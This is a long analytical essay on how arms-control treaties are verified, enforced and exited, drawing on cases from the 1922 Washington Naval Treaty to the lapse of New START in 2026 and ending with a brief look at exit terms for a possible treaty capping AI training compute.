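Some governments use verification as an excuse to avoid a limit. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the 1980s, describes Richard Nixon telling his SALT I negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept. Statements that a limit was unverifiable, or that inspections were too dangerous, are therefore imperfect evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory. The Iraqi recordings are more convincing because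 Saddam was speaking privately.

### Battleships, missiles and pathogens

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why the trade-off is much worse for some weapons than for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. If the uses look alike, a treaty needs closer monitoring. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors will see more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

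They coded 24 technologies on both variables, some for more than one period. The table gives five of their codings.

| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely used is it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships and other large vessels | Yes, by their guns, armour and construction | Widely, in both sectors | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, without inspections |
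| Long-range rockets before 1970 | No, missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites | Narrowly | Proposed freeze of 1964 failed |
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes, most missiles moved to silos | Narrowly | SALT I, later treaties with inspections |
| Nuclear fuel production | No, the same plants can serve reactors or bombs | Narrowly | Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with inspections |
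| Pathogens since 1953 | No | Narrowly in the military, widely in the economy | Biological Weapons Convention, without inspections |

Limits on a technology can become easier to verify over time, as they did with rockets. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the earlier freeze had failed because satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the rockets themselves had changed. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished Soviet missiles from space rockets by their design and launch sites, not by sharper pictures. Better satellites and the changes in rockets probably both helped.

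Agreements on pathogens are especially hard to verify because a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would also expose the research that drug companies most want to protect. The biotechnology industry strongly opposed adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and talks on adding them failed in the early 2000s. Chemical companies had similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention but eventually accepted inspections, since their industry was older and had fewer valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be as hard to control as pathogens, for much the same reasons.

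Their theory predicts that almost no agreement should be possible on a technology like this, yet more than a hundred countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention. They count the case as moderate support because the convention couldn't be verified and the Soviet Union broke it. A sceptic could object that a theory is hard to refute if both a missing treaty and a bad one count as support. The prediction is still useful to a forecaster. If governments sign a deal on a technology that is hard to monitor, their signatures are weak evidence that they will comply.

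The two scholars also knew how the negotiations had ended when they coded the technologies, and some of their evidence is open to dispute. They quote a 1984 report in which the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons. The SIPRI chapter cites an analysis according to which many of the officials involved opposed any such ban. It also says other analysts had made a strong case that a ban could be verified.

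### Suspected and ignored

The Soviet and German violations were detectable. American satellites could find a large structure such as the Krasnoyarsk radar, and less visible violations also left traces. Allied governments had good evidence of German cheating by 1925. American officials suspected the Sverdlovsk laboratory within a year of the outbreak, though they did not learn the scale of the civilian network until Pasechnik defected.

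In both cases the governments that suspected a violation had other priorities. France and Britain were trying to reconcile with Germany, which had joined the League of Nations in September 1926. The United States asked Moscow about Sverdlovsk but never complained to the Security Council. A newspaper column in the files of the CIA (1980) criticised Washington's reluctance to hold the Soviet Union to account. George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989, weeks after Pasechnik's defection, and did not mention germ weapons. Bush had the future of Germany to discuss, and Gorbachev's hold on power was weakening.

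Caution was sometimes justified, because suspicions can be wrong. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists later argued that the "yellow rain" villagers had reported was mostly bee droppings. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, since Iraq had hidden such programmes before.

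One suspicious event may prove little. Suppose that one in five parties to a treaty cheats, and that something suspicious, such as an unexplained epidemic, comes to light in 60 percent of those that cheat and 15 percent of those that don't. After such an event, the chance that the party is cheating is only 50 percent. Officials can therefore interpret the event as innocent or as evidence of cheating, depending on whether they want good relations or a confrontation.

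A potential cheater will take this hesitation into account. In the earlier example, deterring a state that stood to gain 45 required a 75 percent chance of detection, assuming the other side always responds. If the state expects a response to only one detection in three, the same monitoring gives it only a 25 percent chance of facing a response, and it will cheat.

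## What happens after a violation is found

A government that catches its rival cheating still has to decide how to respond. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government from cheating only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Iklé was then a strategist at RAND, an American research institute, and later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He developed the argument in a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?"

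Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's warning that a violator may think it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction." For example, it might dispute the evidence, find new trading partners to get around sanctions, or accept the penalty in order to have the weapon.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short." He distinguished two kinds of military response. With restorative measures, the injured country builds the forces it would have had without the agreement. A cheater who expects nothing worse can reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even." Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. But they require a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must pay for more weapons and risk a more intense arms race.

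Democratic politicians have reasons to avoid that sacrifice. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), a file of White House papers, includes an article in which Senator Malcolm Wallop restated Iklé's argument that leaders may doubt they can convince the public unless the violator confesses. Those who championed the agreement would look foolish, and anyone who declares a violation has to propose a costly new policy. Other parties to the treaty may care even less. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's.

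### When cheating pays

Suppose a government would gain *G* by cheating. The other side has a chance *p* of detecting the violation and, if it does, a chance *q* of responding. A response costs the cheater *L*. Cheating pays when

*G* > *p* × *q* × *L*

If *G* is 10, *L* is 30, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, the expected loss is 7.2, so cheating is worthwhile. If *q* rises to 0.6, the expected loss is 10.8 and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

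Better verification can't always make up for a weak response. If *q* is only 0.3, the expected loss is 9 even when detection is certain, so the government still cheats. The two probabilities are also linked, because leaders find it easier to ignore ambiguous evidence than a clear photograph.

This model also explains why Iklé had little faith in restorative measures. A response that only cancels the gain makes *L* equal to *G*, so the expected loss is smaller than the gain unless detection and response are both certain. If *p* and *q* are both 0.6, the penalty has to be about 2.8 times the gain for the expected loss to match it.

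Verification can also reduce what a government gains by cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) models how inspections affect both the value of evasion to the cheater and the chance of detection. A government that has to hide its missiles may be unable to test them or train crews properly, so they are worth less to it.

### Retaliation over time

Rivals under a treaty repeatedly choose whether to comply. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets *R* per round if both comply and a smaller payoff *P* if both cheat. A side that cheats while the other complies gets *T*, the largest payoff. Suppose the victim takes *k* rounds to detect cheating and respond, after which both sides cheat forever. The cheater then gets *T* for *k* rounds and *P* in every later round.

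A government values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, because it is impatient or unsure that the relationship will last. Complying forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth [*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.5 if the victim responds after one round, about 0.79 if it responds after three, and about 0.93 if it responds after ten. Slow detection therefore makes an agreement much harder to sustain, even if the victim always responds eventually.

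The threat fails if cheating brings a lasting victory. Suppose the cheater gets so far ahead that it receives 4 in every later round instead of 1. Complying yields 3 a round, and cheating yields 5 once and then 4 a round, so cheating is better however much the government cares about the future. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) makes this point about civil wars, in which a faction that seizes the state can eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently.

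A chance of lasting victory also makes deterrence harder. If a cheater has a one-in-four chance of keeping a payoff of 5 forever and otherwise falls back to 1, its expected payoff is 2 in each later round. If cheating is detected after one round, δ must be at least 0.67 instead of 0.5 to deter it. If the chance of victory is above one half, no value of δ is high enough.

The model also assumes that the victim carries out its threat, although retaliation hurts both sides. After the cheating, the victim may prefer to forgive it and go back to getting 3 a round. A cheater who expects this will not take the threat seriously.

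### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

James Fearon's main argument is about the bargaining that comes before enforcement. In his model, two states must choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Until one gives in, both suffer from having no agreement. He models the enforcement that follows as a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A government that cares more about the future is easier to deter from cheating. But it also has more to gain by holding out for a better deal, since it will benefit from that deal for longer. In one of Fearon's examples, both governments discount the future by 10 percent a year and take a year on average to agree in the slowest outcome the model allows. If they discounted it by 5 percent, his formula would give an average of two years.

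Fearon applies this to the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Dulles was willing to pay for an arms race while waiting for better terms. Matthew Evangelista concludes that most American officials in this period preferred the arms race to any deal they could have got. These explanations are hard to tell apart because either would lead a government to reject the deal on offer.

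Governments have little reason to haggle over a deal they expect nobody to enforce, and may settle for vague terms. Hard bargaining over details is therefore a mildly encouraging sign that they expect the agreement to bind them. After a violation, they often have to bargain again, this time over the remedy.

### The Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres east of it. Germany accepted this zone again in the Locarno treaty of 1925, this time voluntarily. Germany had rearmed covertly for years, but it violated the zone openly. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent about 20,000 soldiers into the zone, some 3,000 of them across the Rhine to the west bank, and announced the move in parliament the same day.

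Hitler also tried to discourage a response. He offered France and Belgium a 25-year non-aggression pact and said Germany would rejoin the League of Nations. France had a caretaker government and was weeks from an election. French generals overestimated the German force and told the government that driving it out would require a general mobilisation. Britain did not want to fight over German troops on German soil. On 19 March the League's Council declared that Germany had broken both treaties but imposed no penalty.

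*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) says that Hitler's main tool was to exaggerate German military power. It argues that early military action might at least have kept the Rhineland demilitarised. The German units west of the Rhine had orders to fall back if the French advanced, though historians disagree about how hard those units would have fought first.

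The repeated prisoner's dilemma assumes that a victim can retaliate as effectively later as it can now. This was not true for France, because Germany went on to fortify the border, which made it harder for France to attack in support of Czechoslovakia or Poland.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar farther inland could also help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 American intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

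Former Soviet officials say their government first considered a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. They say it knew the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty and expected the Americans to find the radar quickly but treat it as a technical violation. In the first model's terms, the Soviet government assumed a high *p* and a small *L*. Koch and colleagues caution that the true motive may never be known, and some Pentagon officials thought the Soviets chose the site to help run a missile defence.

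Moscow said at first that the radar was for tracking objects in space, though its design and direction were poorly suited to that. In private, Soviet officials acknowledged by December 1986 that it contradicted the treaty. They also looked for something to trade:

- **October 1985:** Soviet negotiators offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and England, which Moscow said were also illegal.
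- **November 1987:** Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987), in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, proposed a "last resort" to the Soviet leadership. Moscow would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.
- **September 1988:** Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research.

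The ten-year promise would have been valuable to Moscow because Reagan was pursuing a missile defence programme that the treaty restricted. He refused to consider the promise until the Soviet Union had corrected its violations.

The United States was less consistent in its threats than in its demands. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later with the radar still standing. The Defense Department wanted to declare a "material breach", a serious violation that under the Vienna Convention lets the other party suspend or end a treaty. The State Department opposed this, and Reagan never declared one.

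Washington held back the larger treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that became START I. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that no such agreement was possible while the radar existed, and that even halting construction would not be enough. The next day the USSR delegation (1988) repeated that the radar was for tracking space objects.

Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions in September 1989. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid," had openly violated the ABM Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports his reasons for dismantling it, which were to save the treaty, open the way to a strategic arms agreement, and strengthen Moscow's complaints about the American radars.

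Shevardnadze also said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth about the radar. That is hard to believe, since he had signed the 1987 proposal to trade it away. The two countries signed START I in July 1991, while the dismantling was still under way. By February 1993 workers had cut the 19-storey receiver building down to five storeys.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Its inspections ended in 2001, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, and Russia later developed a new cruise missile that the United States concluded violated the treaty. American officials raised the violation with Russia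 in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014.

Russia said for years that no such missile existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the United States released the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile but insisted that it "fully complies with the treaty's requirements", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today*. In July 2014, Russia had also accused the United States of violating the treaty with its Mk-41 launchers, which Washington planned to install at missile-defence sites in Europe (NTI timeline, 2019).

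The Obama administration considered economic and military responses but publicly took none. The Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian missile companies in December 2017 and planned a new sea-launched nuclear missile, partly in response. Meanwhile, Russia deployed several battalions of the 9M729. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and in February 2019 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

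The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States would not stay in a treaty that Russia deliberately violated (Dahlgren 2019, *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty*). On 18 August, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

The American withdrawal was a restorative response in Iklé's sense. It freed the United States to build the same kind of missile, but it also released Russia from the treaty, so Russia could keep its missile without having to withdraw first. Russia had threatened to leave in 2007. Vladimir Putin had complained that other countries near Russia could build such missiles while Russia could not.

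### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, although Moscow kept control over their use. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In return, in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- refrain from using force or economic coercion against it
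- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, with a narrow exception
- seek immediate Security Council help for Ukraine if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons
- consult if questions arose about these commitments.

In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia did not promise to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted that the English text say "assurances" because they thought "guarantees" would imply a military commitment like the one to NATO allies. The memorandum sets no penalties for violations, and Russia could veto Security Council action.

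The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. In early 2014 Russia seized Crimea, violating its promises in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine asked for consultations, and its foreign minister met the American and British foreign ministers in Paris on 5 March, but Russia's foreign minister refused to take part. Russian officials argued that a coup had brought Ukraine's new government to power and that Russia owed it nothing under the memorandum. They later said Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, but the memorandum also includes the promises on borders and force.

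The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. Russia kept Crimea and launched a full invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain then sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, which the memorandum did not require.

It is hard to find a clause of the memorandum that the United States or Britain broke in 2014, though many people describe it as a broken promise to defend Ukraine. Ukraine's greater problem was that it had already carried out its side of the bargain and could not get its warheads back, whereas a country that has stopped building missiles can start again if its rival cheats. Keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine, since it would first have had to gain control of them and then maintain them under heavy pressure from both Moscow and Washington.

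### Why only the radar came down

| Violation | Main leverage of the other parties | What they did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhineland, 1936 | Military force | Condemned Germany | German troops stayed |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, found in 1983 | A new arms treaty that Moscow wanted | Withheld it until Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar | The Soviet Union dismantled it |
| INF missile, made public in 2014 | The treaty itself, which Russia disliked | Left the treaty | Russia kept the missile |
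| Budapest Memorandum, broken in 2014 | Trade, finance and military aid to Ukraine | Imposed sanctions and later sent weapons | Russia kept Crimea and invaded again |

Koch and colleagues think that unequal stakes and resolve may matter most. They compare the Krasnoyarsk radar with Germany after Versailles, Iraq and North Korea. Only the Krasnoyarsk case ended peacefully in compliance. In the others, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. The Soviet Union had much less reason to hold out over the radar, which was unfinished and had never operated. Giving it up meant losing money and pride, but no territory or working weapon.

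Unlike Russia in the INF case, the Soviet Union also still wanted the treaty it was violating, because it hoped the ABM Treaty would restrain American missile defence. The United States kept that treaty in force while it withheld START I, so Gorbachev had something to gain by complying. If Reagan had left the ABM Treaty in 1983, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to tear down the radar.

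Gorbachev's wish for better relations clearly mattered but was not enough on its own. He defended the radar for more than four years after taking office, and his government was still denying the germ-weapons programme when Shevardnadze admitted that the radar was a violation. The radar was visible from space, and the Americans had publicly made an arms treaty depend on it. Germ weapons were much harder to see, and Washington chose to raise them in private.

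Fearon's bargaining model fits the end of the dispute well. Each side held out for its preferred remedy, and the side with more to lose from delay gave in. In 1987 Soviet officials wanted a ten-year promise in exchange for the radar, but two years later they gave up the radar and got nothing in return. By then the Soviet economy was in trouble, and Gorbachev needed cuts in military spending more urgently than George H. W. Bush did.

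Koch and colleagues also conclude that agreements between two parties are generally easier to enforce than those among many. The INF Treaty fits that rule poorly, because the United States needed nobody's permission to respond and still could not get Russia to give up the missile.

These cases probably make reversal look rarer than it is, because violations that governments correct quickly seldom become famous. The Soviet Union also destroyed a smaller radar that it had illegally moved to Gomel, in what is now Belarus, and Iran shipped out its excess heavy water in 2016. Such violations are easier to correct because the violator has little reason to continue them.

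*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) argues that withdrawal is often a poor punishment because it destroys the whole agreement, and a replacement would need new negotiations and perhaps another ratification. The paper recommends penalties that leave the agreement in place. For example, the "snapback" clause in the Iran nuclear deal let the other parties restore sanctions if Iran cheated.

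When the European parties used that clause in 2025, Iran declared the deal over. By then the United States had left the deal and bombed Iran's nuclear sites, so Iran had little left to gain by complying.

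## Open exit: withdrawal, expiry and changed circumstances

A government that no longer wants an agreement can usually withdraw or wait for it to expire instead of cheating. The exit terms determine how soon it can leave and how much time its rival has to prepare.

### The lawful ways out

Most nuclear arms treaties since 1963 have almost the same withdrawal clause. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give notice, usually three or six months ahead, and in most cases say what the events were. The party itself judges whether events qualify, and no court can overrule it, so in practice it only has to wait and give an explanation.

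| Agreement | How long it was to last | Notice for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party ended it | Two years, no reason needed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Indefinite | Six months |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | Six months |
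| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with one extension of up to five | Three months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | Indefinite, with no exit for three years | One year |

Governments can exploit withdrawal clauses. In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then halted the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was resuming that withdrawal and needed to wait only one more day. Many parties still do not accept that it left.

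Suspending a treaty pauses the parties' obligations without ending the treaty. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty's text permits it or all the parties agree. Few arms treaties have a suspension clause, so a government acting alone generally has to accuse the other side of a serious breach or argue that circumstances have changed.

Article 62 of the convention makes the argument from changed circumstances very hard to win. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A party cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused, or use the article to escape a treaty that sets a boundary. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of this argument to get out of a 1977 treaty on building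 dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited the fall of communism, the project's shrinking profits and new environmental knowledge.

Great powers have treated the doctrine more loosely. In 1870, while France and Prussia were at war, Russia announced that changed circumstances had freed it from an 1856 ban on keeping a navy in the Black Sea. The other powers met in London and declared in January 1871 that no state could release itself from a treaty without the other parties' consent. They gave that consent in March, which allowed Russia to rebuild its fleet.

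### Why governments insist on an exit

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a government unless circumstances change in a way that hurts the government, in which case staying in is worth −50. There is a 20 percent chance of that, and a 20 percent chance that the change hurts its rival instead. If neither side can leave, the treaty's expected value to the government is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the government will not sign.

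Now let either side leave. The government loses only 5 if circumstances turn against it, because it can get out after the notice period. But if they turn against the rival, the rival leaves, which costs the government some amount *L*. The treaty is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.2*L* = 5 − 0.2*L*

so the government signs if *L* is below 25. Longer notice reduces *L* by giving it more time to prepare for the rival's departure, but it also has to wait longer when it wants to leave itself. *L* is largest for a country that, like Ukraine, cannot take back what it gave up.

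An exit clause may also make cheating less tempting. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement on AI if the agreement leaves it too little freedom. Perkovich suggests that when the military balance shifts, the side that loses ground will become interested in cheating or withdrawing. But an exit clause does not reliably prevent cheating. Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice. Instead, it secretly built a forbidden missile, which kept the United States bound for longer.

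### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets they could hardly afford. In 1921 Japan's navy took about a third of the national budget. On 6 February 1922 these three countries, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total tonnage of their largest warships:

| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
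| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The treaty also stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years and capped future battleships at 35,000 tons. The United States halted work on thirteen battleships and battlecruisers, two of which it finished as aircraft carriers. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers it had just ordered, and Japan gave up a plan for sixteen modern capital ships. Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength but accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications at bases such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong.

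Competition moved to cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build, so navies began building cruisers up to the maximum size. Some Japanese and Italian ships exceeded it. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser numbers. In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

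No country could end the treaty by giving notice before 31 December 1936, though one at war could suspend its obligations. The treaty would continue after that date unless a party had given two years' notice, and notice from one party would end it for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start. By 1934 they had forced most of the treaty's senior supporters out of the navy, and Japan was demanding equality.

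All the main navies used the notice period to prepare. By early 1935, Japanese designers were working on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. American and Japanese shipyards followed that autumn.

Critics later argued that the treaty had put the countries that complied at a disadvantage. The United States and Britain held back while Japan prepared for war, and Guam and the Philippines remained poorly defended. With few orders for battleships, British makers of armour and heavy guns also closed plants that the country needed when it rearmed.

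The damage to British industry is the best evidence for this view. The argument is weaker for the American fleet, because for years Congress did not fund all the ships the treaty allowed, and it did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until March 1934. Its own spending decisions kept the fleet below the limit, and it might have spent little more without the treaty. The ban on fortifications did limit the United States, but Congress probably would not have paid for large Pacific bases in the 1920s.

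The case for the treaty is that it delayed a battleship race for almost fifteen years. This is convincing for the early 1920s, when the ships were already under construction and the governments scrapped them. It is less convincing after 1929, when the Depression would have cut naval spending anyway. The treaty probably helped Britain and Japan more than the United States, which had the money to outbuild both if Congress had been willing. Some Japanese admirals supported the ratio because they expected Japan to do worse in an open race.

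The treaty held for its fixed term and failed on the first date a party could end it. Its main limits held even after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and decided to leave the League of Nations in 1933. A forecaster in 1930 should therefore have given the battleship limits much better odds of lasting to 1936 than to 1938.

### The end of the ABM Treaty, 2001–2002

The ABM Treaty had no fixed term, and either side could leave at any time on six months' notice. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, and it ended on 13 June 2002. George W. Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states.

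Washington said the extraordinary events that justified its withdrawal were the efforts of other states and groups to obtain long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction. None of the smaller states it feared could yet reach the American mainland with a nuclear missile. Russia was complying with the treaty, as Perkovich notes, and the most likely attackers were not parties to it. Moscow could dispute the reasoning but had no legal way to stop the withdrawal.

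The notice surprised few people. In March 1999 the Senate had voted 97 to 3 for a policy of deploying a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Bush had campaigned on missile defence and spent much of 2001 trying to persuade Vladimir Putin to abandon the treaty jointly.

Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The response was mild partly because Russia had thousands of warheads and the United States had no working national defence against them. Putin also wanted good relations with Washington after the attacks of September 2001 and a binding deal on nuclear cuts, which became the Moscow Treaty. Russia did drop START II, which left it free to keep its multiple-warhead missiles.

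The Russian response grew over time. The United States placed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as an answer to the American withdrawal. It is hard to say how many of these weapons Russia would have built anyway, because some of the research dated from Soviet times and Putin had domestic reasons to blame Washington.

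Perkovich writes that many foreign observers concluded that the United States is powerful enough to leave agreements without severe consequences. That was roughly true in 2002, but a forecaster who asked only whether Russia would retaliate within a year would have missed most of the damage.

### New START, 2023–2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Isachenkov 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

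Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice. Suspension suited it better because it could shut out inspectors while the United States remained legally bound by the caps. Washington called the suspension legally invalid. The next month, Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, quoted a Russian diplomat as saying that Moscow had stopped all exchange of information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Russia soon clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded to the halt in information exchange by withholding its own data.

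New START could not continue past 5 February 2026 under its existing terms. Dumbacher explains in *Nukes Without Limits* that the treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021. Both governments therefore knew the end date five years ahead, far more warning than any notice period would have given them, and they still had no replacement.

Putin proposed in September 2025 that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for another year. Donald Trump at first called this a "good idea" but never formally accepted it. Liang reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi also discussed a six-month informal understanding just as the treaty expired. No such understanding followed. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out,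 and to address China's growing arsenal.

*No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision to let the treaty lapse. It argues that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, after years of flouting it, so an extension would have bound only the United States. That is a fair description of the inspections and data exchanges, but it is less accurate about the warhead limits. Putin had offered to keep those limits if the United States did the same, and by the US government's own account, Russia had exceeded them slightly at most.

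Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that both countries could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years, mainly by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) puts the possible Russian increase at up to 60 percent.

No public evidence appears to show that either had done so by early December 2026, though a modest increase would be hard to see without inspections. American policy has moved in two directions. DiNanno said in February that the United States could draw on its stored warheads if the president ordered it. But the Pentagon has since been drafting guidance that gives less weight to destroying enemy nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Destroying those forces is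 one of the main arguments for a larger long-range arsenal. The same guidance would give short-range nuclear weapons a bigger role.

Diplomacy has produced little. On 20 October the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with Washington, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. A month later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement had no timetable and that Putin said afterwards nobody would be forced to comply.

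China's position may have softened slightly, because Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any talks. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up. He called such a reduction "a hard thing" to do.

Both sides seem to have kept to the old caps after the treaty ended, as happened with SALT II, but each side's restraint now depends on what it believes the other is doing.

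### A notice period for limits on AI

In July 2026, Finke surveyed the exit terms of treaties including the Washington, ABM and Non-Proliferation treaties for lessons that could apply to an agreement limiting AI. The treaties set an expiry date or let parties withdraw, but none defines when its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits no longer needed.

That matters more for the cap on training compute that Finke considers than for a ban on germ weapons, which governments mean to keep forever. Such a cap has growing economic costs, and most proposals would end it when AI becomes safe enough. Finke suggests a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. Any party could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

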